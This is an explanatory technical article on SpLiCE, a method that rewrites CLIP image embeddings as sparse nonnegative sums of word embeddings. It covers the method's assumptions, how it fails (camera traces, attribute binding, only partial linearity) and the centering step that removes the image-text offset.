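# Rewriting CLIP image embeddings as sparse nonnegative sums of words

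## CLIP embeddings and the idea of writing one in words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One takes an image and the other takes text, and each returns a list of several hundred numbers, called a vector or an embedding. The two lists have the same length, so a simple calculation can measure how well an image and a text match. Researchers use CLIP embeddings to classify and search images, and captioning and image-generation systems build on them.

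The numbers in a CLIP embedding mean nothing to a human reader. A few methods try to make an image's embedding readable by rewriting it as a short list of ordinary words, each with a weight that is zero or positive. The best known is SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues presented in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). It needs no further training of CLIP and no labelled images. This approach is possible because CLIP can embed words as well as images.

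### How CLIP puts images and texts in one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of an image and a text. The texts are free captions, such as "Pepper the aussie pup" in the paper's diagram, rather than class labels. For each batch of N pairs, the image encoder turns the images into vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and the text encoder turns the captions into vectors $t_1, \dots, t_N$. The program scales every vector to length one, then compares every image with every caption. This produces an N×N table with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches elsewhere. Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal entries relative to the others.

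The measure of comparison is cosine similarity. For two vectors of length one, it is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

$$z \cdot t = z[1]\,t[1] + z[2]\,t[2] + \dots + z[d]\,t[d].$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

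The training loss turns each row and each column of the table into a multiple-choice question. Given image i, which of the N captions belongs to it? Given caption i, which image? With a learned scale factor s (the inverse of what the paper calls the temperature), the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,z_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,z_i\cdot t_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,z_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,z_j\cdot t_i}}\right].$$

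The first fraction is the probability of the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability of the right image for caption i. Both encoders can lower the loss only through these cross-comparisons, so they end up using directions in a coordinated way, and a picture of a dog lies closer to "a dog" than to "a plane". Images and texts share one space in this fairly weak sense. The loss requires a true pair to score higher than the mismatches, but it does not require the two vectors to coincide. In practice, image and text embeddings occupy regions that are offset from each other, and SpLiCE removes this offset as its first step.

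The shared space allows classification without any further training, which the literature calls zero-shot classification. One writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the resulting sentences, and assigns the image to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with it. Suppose a photograph has these similarities (the numbers are invented):

| Class sentence | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
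|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.28 | 28 | 98.2% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.24 | 24 | 1.8% |
| A photo of a car. | 0.19 | 19 | 0.01% |

The prediction is "dog". The last two columns follow the sample code of *open clip*, an open-source implementation of CLIP. The code multiplies the cosines by 100 and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides the results by their sum. The 0.04 gap between the cosines for dog and cat therefore makes dog $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as cat. The predicted label depends only on the order of the cosines, so an altered embedding that keeps this order gives the same prediction, even if it differs considerably from the original.

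### Why the numbers are unreadable

One might hope that each coordinate stands for something, so that the 217th number is large for dogs and the 218th for beaches. The loss gives no reason to expect this. Take any rotation Q of the space and apply it to every image embedding and every text embedding. Rotations preserve angles, so

$$(Qz)\cdot(Qt) = z\cdot t,$$

and every similarity, every zero-shot prediction and the loss itself stay exactly as they were. Yet each new coordinate is now a mixture of the old ones. If the 217th coordinate had tracked dogs before, it would no longer do so, and CLIP would work just as well. (Some quirk of the optimization procedure could still make certain axes special, but the objective does not ask for it.) *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)* (2025) likewise takes as its starting point that the dimensions of CLIP's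 vectors are not directly interpretable. Whatever meaning the embedding has must therefore lie in directions, and the text encoder supplies thousands of directions that come with names.

The obvious way to use them is to embed a long list of words, compute the cosine similarity of each with the image, and read off the top ten. This gives a ranking, but not a breakdown into parts, because it scores every word on its own. An idealized example shows the trouble. Let the embeddings of "horse" and "beach" stand at right angles, and let an image of a horse on a beach have the embedding

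$$z = 0.8\,\text{horse} + 0.6\,\text{beach},$$

which has length one. Let "mare" and "pony" each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "horse" and of 0 with "beach". Their similarities with the image are then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The ranking reads horse 0.80, mare 0.72, pony 0.72, beach 0.60. With twenty more words for horses in the list, "beach" would drop out of the top ten altogether, though it accounts for a large part of the vector.

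The result changes if we ask instead which words *add up* to the image. Once "horse" enters the sum with weight 0.8, the remainder is 0.6 times "beach", which has zero similarity with "mare". "Mare" is therefore close to the image only through the part that "horse" already accounts for. Bhalla and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier work that represented the image by concept similarity scores. They argue that such scores do not decompose the embedding, and that a long table of them, some negative, is hard to interpret.

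### The target form

Put the text embeddings of m vocabulary words side by side as the columns $c_1, \dots, c_m$ of a matrix C. Signal-processing researchers call such a matrix a dictionary and its columns atoms, whether or not the columns have anything to do with language; here they do. The aim is to find weights w such that

$$z \approx Cw = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_mc_m, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \|w\|_0 \text{ small}.$$

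The "ℓ0 norm" of w, written $\|w\|_0$, is the number of nonzero entries in w. If a vector of 15,000 weights has only twelve nonzero entries, its ℓ0 norm is 12, and we can print it as a list of twelve words.

The sum has a convenient consequence for classification. The similarity of a class sentence t with Cw is $\sum_i w_i\,(t \cdot c_i)$, up to rescaling, so each word makes its own identifiable contribution to the score of each class. (Centering, the step that removes the image-text offset, adds a constant term for each class.)

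The published version of SpLiCE uses a vocabulary of 15,000 words and two-word phrases to describe embeddings with 512 coordinates. With so many more words than coordinates, and no restriction on the weights w, there would generally be infinitely many ways to write an embedding exactly, nearly all of them using hundreds or thousands of words. Requiring w to be sparse narrows the choice, but the result only approximates the embedding. Sparsity also keeps the description short enough for a person to take in. Bhalla and colleagues cite a finding that users best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and linguistic studies in which people describe an object with up to 20 properties. They recommend between 10 and 30 words per image.

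One reason to require nonnegative weights is that a negative amount of a word rarely means anything. Minus "tiger" has no clear meaning, even if one might read minus "day" as "night". Bhalla and colleagues also checked whether CLIP places opposites in opposite directions, which would give a cosine similarity of −1. The average for 71 pairs of antonyms was 0.72, or 0.14 after centering. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding little, with an average similarity between a word and its negation of 0.87, or 0.61 after centering. Subtracting a word's embedding is therefore different from negating the word. Negative weights would also let near-synonyms cancel. In the toy example, "mare" minus 0.9 times "horse" is a small vector with no clear meaning. A fitting procedure could use it to match a leftover part of the image embedding, which would put both words on the list for no reason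 that a reader could recover.

Finding the sparsest good sum exactly is out of the question. There are about 10<sup>35</sup> ways to choose ten words out of 15,000, and the general problem of choosing the best subset is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all cases in reasonable time. According to Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, approximate methods become necessary unless the number of candidates is very small, say below 30. The usual way round is to replace the count with the ℓ1 norm,

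$$\|w\|_1 = |w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_m|,$$

which for nonnegative weights is simply their total. One then looks for weights that fit the embedding well and have a small total.

It is not obvious that a small total should produce zeros, and not just many small weights. Mairal and colleagues explain it with a single variable. Suppose the best-fitting weight without any penalty is β > 0, and one minimizes

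$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - w)^2 + \lambda |w|.$$

The solution is w = β − λ if β exceeds λ, and exactly zero otherwise. This is because the ℓ1 penalty pulls w towards zero with constant strength λ, however small w already is. The pull of a squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, fades as w shrinks, so its solution is β/(1 + λ), which is positive whenever β is. With λ = 0.5, a strong candidate at β = 0.9 ends at 0.4 under the ℓ1 penalty and 0.6 under the squared one, while a weak candidate at β = 0.3 ends at 0 under the ℓ1 penalty and 0.2 under the squared one. The ℓ1 penalty removes the weak candidate, but it also takes 0.5 off the strong one, and it shrinks every weight it keeps in this way. λ doesn't directly set the number of words. Raising it usually gives a shorter list, but Mairal and colleagues show a case with several variables in which raising it brings a variable back.

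### Where the method comes from

Sparse sums are much older than CLIP. In signal processing, researchers had long approximated signals as combinations of a few elements from a fixed, mathematically designed dictionary, such as wavelets. Olshausen and Field (1996) instead learned the dictionary from data. Mairal and colleagues write that this experiment, on small patches of natural images, showed that the procedure could discover underlying structure in them. In their title, Olshausen and Field compared the result to the receptive fields of simple cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex. In the same year, Tibshirani's Lasso popularized the ℓ1 norm in statistics, though geophysicists had used it for similar purposes in the 1970s.

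Computational linguists then used sparse vectors to represent the meanings of words. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) learned a "non-negative sparse embedding" that they intended to be interpretable, and Faruqui and colleagues (2015) built word vectors that were sparse and overcomplete, meaning they used more atoms than the original vectors had dimensions. In computer vision, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proposed an "interpretable basis decomposition" to explain what image models compute. Bhalla and colleagues draw on this work to argue for positive weights, because "negations of concepts are not as interpretable as positive concepts."

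A year before SpLiCE, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023) published the method most similar to it, using a greedy algorithm to express CLIP image embeddings as sparse combinations of text embeddings. They allowed negative weights and chose a separate set of concepts for each classification task. SpLiCE also writes each embedding as a sparse sum, but it requires nonnegative weights and uses one general vocabulary for every image, so people can apply it to a collection of photographs without first deciding what to look for.

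SpLiCE also goes back, in a way, to the fixed dictionaries that preceded Olshausen and Field. Plenty of current work still learns the dictionary. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* writes each embedding as a combination of at most k learned directions, using the same kind of sum as above. A learned dictionary can adapt to whatever the embeddings contain, but its directions have no names, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for. SpLiCE's directions are named from the start, though it is an open question whether the names are the right ones.

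In one example, Bhalla and colleagues show the weights for a photograph of a foal lying on a beach next to a horse, taken from MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Three of the seven highest-weighted terms describe the animals: "wild horses" (0.10), "mare" (0.07) and "horse" (0.02). "Beach sand" (0.03) describes the place, and "resting" (0.01) describes the posture, with the same weight as "kissing". The second-highest weight, 0.08, is for "blackandwhite bw", which describes the look of the photograph, something the human caption does not mention. The phrase plainly comes from web captions, and no one would use it to describe the scene aloud.

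The weights are not probabilities. They are small partly because of the shrinkage described above, so SpLiCE rescales the sum to length one when it rebuilds the embedding. The near-synonyms "wild horses", "mare" and "horse" all stay in the list because their embeddings are less alike than those in the toy example, and each still improves the fit a little. The list does not show whether "mare" is a separate animal from the "wild horses". The caption does not support "kissing", which may be a fair description of two heads close together or may just be a word that happened to fit.

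## When an image embedding can be a short sum of words

CLIP's training does not guarantee that an image embedding lies close to any short sum of word embeddings, even though the word list for the foal on the beach looks plausible. Bhalla and colleagues therefore worked out conditions on images and on CLIP that are sufficient for such a sum to exist. The proof takes a few lines. Several of the conditions are false if taken literally, so it matters how far each is from being true and how that gap affects the word list.

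### The conditions and the proof

The argument starts from a simple model of where images and captions come from. Behind every image stands a list of amounts, $\omega = (\omega_1, \dots, \omega_k)$, one for each concept that a single English word can name. The amounts are zero or positive: so much horse, so much beach, no tiger. A second variable, ε, holds everything else, such as camera orientation and lighting for an image or sentence structure for a text. Write F(ω, ε) for the embedding CLIP gives to an image with these ingredients, and G(ω, ε) for the embedding of a text with them. Bhalla and colleagues then assume:

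- Images contain few concepts. At most α entries of ω are nonzero, where α is much smaller than k.
- Only concepts affect the embedding. Changing ε changes neither F nor G, so one can write F(ω) and G(ω).
- The encoders are linear in concepts. Adding two lists of amounts adds their embeddings, and multiplying a list by a number multiplies its embedding by the same number.
- The two encoders agree. F(ω) = G(ω) for every ω.

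For the proof, let $e_i$ be the list with one unit of concept i and nothing else, so that $\omega = \sum_i \omega_i e_i$. Then

$$z = F(\omega, \varepsilon) = F(\omega) = F\Big(\sum_i \omega_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i \omega_i F(e_i) = \sum_i \omega_i\, G(e_i).$$

We can drop ε because only concepts affect the embedding. Linearity lets us move F inside the sum, which turns the image embedding into a sum of "pure" image vectors, one for each concept. Agreement between the encoders lets us replace each image vector with the corresponding text vector. Since ω has at most α nonzero entries, the sum has at most α terms.

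Turning this into a sum of word embeddings requires another assumption. $G(e_i)$ is the embedding of a text that expresses only concept i, and the proof needs that text to be the bare word, so that $G(e_i) = c_i$, the column for that word in the dictionary C. The proof in the paper's appendix uses this as a fifth assumption, but the main text of the published version lists only four. (An earlier version stated it in the main text.) With this assumption, z = Cω, so the word weights w are the concept amounts ω, which the model requires to be nonnegative.

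The theorem establishes that a short sum exists, but not that it is unique. If the embedding of "foal" equalled the sum of the embeddings of "young" and "horse", two different short lists would reproduce the same image embedding exactly, and nothing in the proof favours the one that matches ω. Exact linearity also conflicts slightly with how CLIP works, because doubling every amount would double the length of the embedding, but CLIP embeddings always have length one. Linearity can therefore hold only up to rescaling, so the weights give only relative amounts.

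### Camera traces, ambiguous words and other failures

Whether an image contains few concepts depends on how we count overlapping ones. A photograph of a mare also shows a horse, a mammal and an animal, and a vocabulary of 15,000 terms has many such overlaps. The list ω is short only if one of these words stands for the rest, and the model includes no rule for choosing which.

The claim that only concepts affect the embedding is easier to test, and clearly false. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) randomly recompressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs, often too slightly for a person to see. For each of 47 image encoders, they trained a linear classifier to identify the treatment from the embedding alone. For some of the models trained on image-text pairs, the group that includes CLIP, the classifier was more than 80%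 accurate on JPEG compression (six levels, so guessing gives 17%) and on sharpening and resizing (three levels each).

Image embeddings also carry information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues masked 95% of each picture to stop a classifier from guessing the camera from the subject. With embeddings from any of the CLIP-type models, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some models more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine makes. In a separate test on unmasked pictures, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one large CLIP model came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or other), compared with 53% for the least sensitive encoder tested. Some of the 70% may reflect what people photograph with their phones, since the subjects were visible.

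Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge a failure of this kind. The embeddings they rebuild from words often have a low cosine similarity with the originals, which they attribute to non-semantic "noise" that a sum of words cannot reproduce. But even in their own examples, concepts and noise are not cleanly separated, because the vocabulary has words for some of what their model classes as noise. Lighting belongs to the noise term ε, yet "blackandwhite bw" appears among the words for the foal, and "macro shot" appears among those for another image.

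Camera traces may affect which words enter the list. If they pointed in directions unrelated to any word, they would only lower the reconstruction cosine, but camera settings vary with what is photographed. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) sorted the captions of about 40 million web images that still carried their camera data into 6,238 topics. Photographs with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land. The researchers then trained small models with CLIP's loss on three subsets in which the association between topic and camera settings was stronger than usual, natural or weaker. The stronger the association was, the more the type of camera interfered with finding pictures of the same thing. Such training rewards an encoder for treating a long lens as weak evidence of football. A word could then enter the list partly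 because of the lens, though this is an inference from how the traces arise, and the experiments did not measure it.

CLIP's image and text encoders also don't agree, because their embeddings occupy regions that are offset from each other. SpLiCE's centering step addresses the offset, but another mismatch remains in how adjectives attach to objects.

The remaining, unlisted assumption concerns single words. A single word is an unusual caption, and its embedding reflects the string's various uses on the web. In ImageNet's "face powder" class, "benefit" is one of the most common words in the decompositions because Benefit is a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the pictures. CLIP's association may well be right here, but a reader who takes "benefit" in its ordinary sense will be misled. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead builds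 the vector for a concept from several captions, by averaging their text embeddings and rescaling the result. Averaging should reduce the influence of any one phrasing, but it requires choosing the captions.

### How linear are the embeddings?

Linearity carries most of the weight in the proof, and Bhalla and colleagues tested it directly. They took two images, placed one in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and the other in the bottom right, and embedded the composite. Then they looked for the two weights that bring the weighted sum of the separate embeddings closest to the embedding of the composite:

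$$w_a z_a + w_b z_b \approx z_{ab}.$$

For text, they simply appended one caption to another.

| Inputs | Fitted weights | Cosine of sum with composite | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48, 0.45 | 0.76 | 42% |
| CIFAR100 images | 0.45, 0.42 | 0.75 | 44% |
| MIT States images | 0.48, 0.45 | 0.76 | 42% |
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59, 0.47 | 0.88 | 23% |

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the composite is approximately the average of its parts, since the weights are close to one half. Linearity does predict near-equal weights for two pictures of the same size. The cosines are less impressive, because the squared cosine in a least-squares fit is the share of the target's squared length that the sum accounts for, and a cosine of 0.76 gives a share of only 0.58. The last column gives the share left unexplained.

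Even 58% may be flattering. CLIP's image embeddings all share a common component, which is why two MSCOCO images have an average cosine of about 0.3 before centering and about zero after it. If the test used uncentered embeddings, some of the fit comes from this shared component and has nothing to do with the two pictures. The reported numbers suggest that it did. For a least-squares fit, the squared length of the sum must equal the squared cosine, so with ρ for the cosine between the two original images,

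$$0.48^2 + 0.45^2 + 2(0.48)(0.45)\rho = 0.76^2,$$

which gives ρ ≈ 0.33. The calculation uses averages where it should use individual pairs, so it is rough, but 0.33 is what one would expect from uncentered embeddings and far from what one would expect from centered ones.

We can estimate how much this matters with three unrelated images whose embeddings all have cosines of 0.33 with one another. The best weighted sum of two of them has a cosine of 0.40 with the third, so the baseline for the test is about 0.4 rather than zero. If we remove the same shared component from the two originals and the composite, the ImageNet cosine drops from 0.76 to about 0.6, and the explained share drops to a little over a third.

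The composite is two small pictures on an empty canvas, and neither original contains the canvas or the layout. Part of the unexplained remainder may come from this difference rather than from a failure of linearity. The test also adds whole images together, without using words or isolating single concepts.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ran a test closer to what the proof requires. They used collections of images in which attributes vary in a controlled way, such as dSprites, where simple shapes vary in form, orientation, position, size and colour. After centering the embeddings, they averaged those of all the images that share a value, such as all the squares, to get a vector for that value. They then checked how well the sum of the vectors for an image's form, colour and other attributes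 reproduces that image's embedding.

The score is R², the share of variance that the sums explain, where 1 means perfect additivity. CLIP and related models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the dataset, while a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Uselis and colleagues computed the score only within the directions that linear classifiers use to recognize these attributes, so camera traces and other noise outside those directions cannot explain the shortfall. The embeddings themselves are only partly additive, even over simple attributes.

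The same work gives a reason to expect some linearity in a good encoder. Suppose a linear classifier for each attribute, trained on a limited set of attribute combinations, works on every other combination and makes the same predictions whichever valid set it was trained on. For two-valued attributes and standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that the embeddings must then be sums of one vector per attribute, with changes in different attributes at right angles. Among the models they tested, those with higher R² also did better on combinations the classifiers had not seen. The right angles help with word lists, because a word for one attribute then doesn't account for part of another.

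### Which adjective goes with which object

A perfectly linear encoder would still leave something out. Consider a picture of a red cube next to a blue sphere. Its sum of single words would be

$$w_1\,\text{red} + w_2\,\text{cube} + w_3\,\text{blue} + w_4\,\text{sphere},$$

and so would the sum for a blue cube next to a red sphere. Addition has no order and no brackets. With single words, no choice of weights says which colour belongs to which shape.

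Whether this loses anything depends on whether CLIP encodes the pairing. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that CLIP treats a scene as a "bag of words", an unordered collection of concepts, as earlier work had suggested, but only when comparing images with texts. Given a picture of two objects and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped, CLIP scored the correct caption higher 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three synthetic datasets, close to the 50% expected by chance.

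Koishigarina and colleagues then looked at each kind of embedding separately. For each object, they trained a linear classifier to identify its attribute, such as the colour of the cube, and tested it on pairings that had not occurred in training. The classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time from image embeddings and 99% to 100% from text embeddings, where guessing would give 12% or 25%. High accuracy alone does not show that an embedding records which attribute belongs to which object, because encoders deliberately trained to ignore pairings still allowed 66% from images and 85% from text, but CLIP's embeddings did much better. In a further test, a classifier on image embeddings could detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with over 80% accuracy, in scenes of up to 35 objects. Red objects and spheres are both common in such a scene, so only the combination distinguishes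 the red sphere.

So the image embedding contains the pairing, but in a form that the text embeddings don't match. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the directions that the classifiers use in the two kinds of embedding and found cosines of only 0.09 to 0.20. Centering the embeddings cannot fix this mismatch, because a linear classifier can absorb the subtracted mean in its threshold, leaving its direction almost unchanged. A learned linear map on the text embeddings raised the cosines to between 0.65 and 0.78 and the accuracy on swapped captions to between 94% and 97%, with CLIP itself unchanged. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark with real photographs, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%.

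Two images that differ only in which object is red have different embeddings. A sum of single words has no term for this difference, so it goes into the remainder, the part of the embedding that the words leave unexplained. Which object is red is part of what the picture means, so the remainder must contain some semantics as well as the non-semantic noise to which Bhalla and colleagues attribute it. The camera experiments show that there is plenty of such noise.

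SpLiCE's vocabulary includes two-word phrases, but a phrase like "red cube" probably does little at present to show which color belongs to which object. If CLIP cannot tell whether "red cube and blue sphere" or its swapped version better fits an image, the shorter phrases are unlikely to distinguish the two cases reliably. Phrases might work if the text embeddings were mapped as above, although the vocabulary would need one for every combination worth distinguishing.

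### What nonnegative weights gain and cost

The proof assumes that an image contains a zero or positive amount of each concept, so the weights are nonnegative. In a solver, nonnegativity is an extra restriction. It makes the list of words easier to read but may worsen the fit, because a weighted sum with negative terms could come closer to the embedding.

The antonym measurements suggest that allowing only nonnegative weights loses little when representing opposites. After centering, antonym pairs have a mean cosine of 0.14, which is close to a right angle, so "day" and "night" would typically behave as two separate concepts. A sum can describe a night scene by giving "night" a positive weight, without subtracting "day". With a standard deviation of 0.22, perhaps a quarter of the pairs have a cosine below zero, but true opposites at −1 would be about five standard deviations from the mean.

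Adding negated words such as "not dog" to the vocabulary would not provide a usable substitute for negative weights, because CLIP gives a word and its negation similar embeddings. With or without centering, the two are more alike on average than an MSCOCO photograph and its own caption.

There are nevertheless things a negative weight could say. Suppose most horses in CLIP's training data stand in meadows, so that the embedding of "horse" leans towards "meadow". In two dimensions, let

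$$\text{horse} = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad \text{meadow} = (0,\ 1),$$

and let a horse in an empty studio have the embedding (1, 0). Then 1.25 times "horse" minus 0.75 times "meadow" gives (1, 0) exactly, and the result even makes sense: a horse without the usual meadow. With nonnegative weights the best available sum is 0.8 times "horse", which has a cosine of 0.8 with the image and leaves 36% of the squared length unexplained.

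As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes, the nonnegative combinations of a set of vectors form a cone, and a vector has an exact nonnegative decomposition only if it lies in that cone. The embedding of the studio horse lies outside the cone spanned by "horse" and "meadow". Before centering, the cone spanned by CLIP's word embeddings is probably quite narrow, because all text embeddings lean in the same direction.

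Centering changes this more than one might expect. SpLiCE subtracts the vocabulary's own mean, so the centered words, before rescaling, add up to zero. Let $r_i > 0$ be the length of word i at that stage. Then $\sum_i r_i c_i = 0$, and moving one word to the other side gives

$$-c_1 = \frac{1}{r_1}\,(r_2c_2 + r_3c_3 + \dots + r_mc_m).$$

The negative of the "meadow" vector is thus a nonnegative sum of all the other word vectors. Any vector that can be written as a weighted sum of word vectors can therefore be written with nonnegative weights. By Carathéodory's theorem, such a sum needs at most 512 words for an embedding with 512 coordinates.

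Once the embeddings are centered, nonnegative weights can in principle still represent any image, but the list of words may be longer. A negative weight on "meadow" can be replaced by a positive weight on a single word that points away from it, as "studio" might. If no such word exists, the solver has to use several words or leave that part of the embedding unexplained. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, allowing negative weights improved reconstruction cosine only marginally, and the resulting words matched human captions less well.

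## Centering: removing the offset between images and text

The image-text offset is the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and their captions. With $\mu_I$ for the mean of the image embeddings and $\mu_T$ for the mean of the caption embeddings, the offset is

$$g = \mu_I - \mu_T,$$

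and for CLIP its length was 0.82. If images and captions occupied the same region, the length would be close to zero. Liang and colleagues found similar offsets in other models trained in the same way, including models for videos and medical images.

SpLiCE subtracts each modality's mean embedding before selecting words. This changes which words fit an image best, but removes only part of the mismatch between image and text embeddings.

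### Where the offset comes from

Part of the offset exists before training starts. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs to a narrow cone, meaning that the outputs point in nearly the same direction. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between an untrained image network's outputs for different photographs. Random noise also produced a narrow cone, so the effect does not depend on the content of the pictures. They attribute the effect to the nonlinear steps between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that a wide random layer followed by ReLU very probably brings two vectors of similar length closer in direction, unless they were already almost parallel. Each further layer therefore narrows the cone. The cone's direction depends on the random weights, and 25 initializations of one network produced 25 separate cones from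 the same data. CLIP's two encoders have separate weights, so image and text embeddings start out in different cones.

Training could pull the cones together, but CLIP's loss gives it little reason to. Split each embedding into its mean and a remainder, $z_i = \mu_I + x_i$ and $t_j = \mu_T + y_j$, and suppose that both means are perpendicular to all the remainders. Then

$$z_i \cdot t_j = \mu_I \cdot \mu_T + x_i \cdot y_j.$$

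The first term is the same for every pair, so it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction in the loss by the same number and cancels. An offset of this kind therefore doesn't affect comparisons between captions or between images. Because the whole vector has length one, the offset leaves less length for the remainders, but the learned scale factor s can partly make up for that.

The loss may even keep the two sets apart. Liang and colleagues shifted the images and captions towards each other in small steps, rescaled them and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's final scale factor of 100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. With smaller scale factors, closing the offset lowered the loss. A simulation with six image-caption pairs on a sphere reproduced this pattern, but only when two of the images lay closer to each other's captions than to their own. Such errors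 add more to the loss when the scale factor is high. Moving the sets apart probably reduces this effect, because it shrinks the differences between the cosines.

Liang and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch on MSCOCO. When the image and text embeddings started in separate cones, as they usually do, the offset grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Training therefore creates an offset even when there is almost none at the start, and the final offset is larger when the cones start out separate.

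Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the training loss alone can create the offset. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, moved its embeddings onto those of the first before training, and used two copies of the same picture as each pair. This removed the second modality, the separate cones and the mismatched pairs. They trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier could then tell which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy, up from 50% before training. But when embeddings had only three coordinates, training on 1,000 real image-caption pairs closed the offset, so the offset seems to require a space with more dimensions.

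The experiment with identical pictures shows that the loss can separate two sets by itself, but not that it produces most of CLIP's offset. The squared distance between the means rose only to 0.06, whereas CLIP's is 0.67 (0.82²). Liang and colleagues got a much larger offset from real captions even when they aligned the cones first, which suggests that imperfect pairs contribute, though both experiments used tiny training sets compared with CLIP's.

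For word decompositions, whether the offset is the same for every image matters more than where it comes from, because subtracting a single vector removes a shared offset.

### Why the offset blocks a nonnegative sum

A toy example in three dimensions shows the problem. Let an image and its caption share the content s = (0.6, 0, 0). Every image also has the component (0, 0, 0.8), and every text has (0, 0, −0.8). The two embeddings are then

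$$\text{image} = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8), \qquad \text{caption} = (0.6,\ 0,\ -0.8).$$

The image and caption embeddings both have length one, and their cosine is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. An unrelated image with content (0, 0.6, 0) has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its cosine with the first image is 0.64. The first image is therefore much closer to the unrelated image than to its own caption.

Zero-shot classification and search still work here. The caption's cosine with the unrelated image is −0.64, so the right image still scores higher. A nonnegative sum of words does not work at all. The third coordinate of every word is −0.8, so even a word with exactly the right content has a cosine of −0.28 with the image, and all others do worse. For any nonnegative weights that give a nonzero sum,

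$$\|z - Cw\|^2 = 1 - 2\,z\cdot Cw + \|Cw\|^2 > 1,$$

because $z \cdot Cw$ is negative. An empty list has an error of exactly 1, so the best list is the empty one. With negative weights, a solver could match the image perfectly by subtracting a word whose embedding is (−0.6, 0, −0.8), but a reader could do little with a list that consists of minus the opposite.

Subtracting each modality's mean and rescaling to length one turns the image and its caption into (1, 0, 0) and the unrelated image into (0, 1, 0):

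| Pair | Cosine before centering | Cosine after centering |
|---|---|---|
| Image and its caption | −0.28 | 1 |
| Image and unrelated image | 0.64 | 0 |
| Caption and unrelated image | −0.64 | 0 |

In MSCOCO, the average cosine is about 0.3 both between two images and between two captions, but Bhalla and colleagues found an average of around zero between an image and a caption. The average cosine within a large set is roughly the squared length of its mean, so each mean has a length of about √0.3, or 0.55. The average of around zero across the sets indicates that the two means are nearly perpendicular, whereas in the toy example they point in opposite directions. The offset then has a length of about √(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.77, which is close to the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured.

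With perpendicular means, the offset limits the fit but doesn't rule one out. If a word's remainder matches the image's exactly, the two embeddings differ only in their means, and their cosine is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. No word embedding contains the image mean, and each one adds a text mean that the image lacks. Bhalla and colleagues' claim that the offset prevents a nonnegative decomposition holds for the toy example but is too strong for these averages. Omitting the centering did, however, worsen their results for accuracy, reconstruction cosine and agreement with captions.

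### The centering procedure in SpLiCE

SpLiCE uses two means. One is the average embedding of the MSCOCO training images, $\mu_I$, and the other is the average text embedding of the 15,000 vocabulary terms, which we can call $\mu_V$. The steps are:

1. Subtract $\mu_V$ from the text embedding of each word and rescale the result to length one. These vectors are the columns of the dictionary C.
2. Subtract $\mu_I$ from the image embedding and rescale the result to length one.
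3. Find nonnegative weights w that bring Cw close to this centered image embedding with few words.
4. To return to CLIP's original space, rescale Cw to length one, add $\mu_I$ and rescale again.

Writing σ for rescaling to length one, $z_0$ for the original image embedding and $t_i$ for the text embedding of word i, this gives

$$c_i = \sigma(t_i - \mu_V), \qquad z = \sigma(z_0 - \mu_I), \qquad \hat z_0 = \sigma\big(\sigma(Cw) + \mu_I\big).$$

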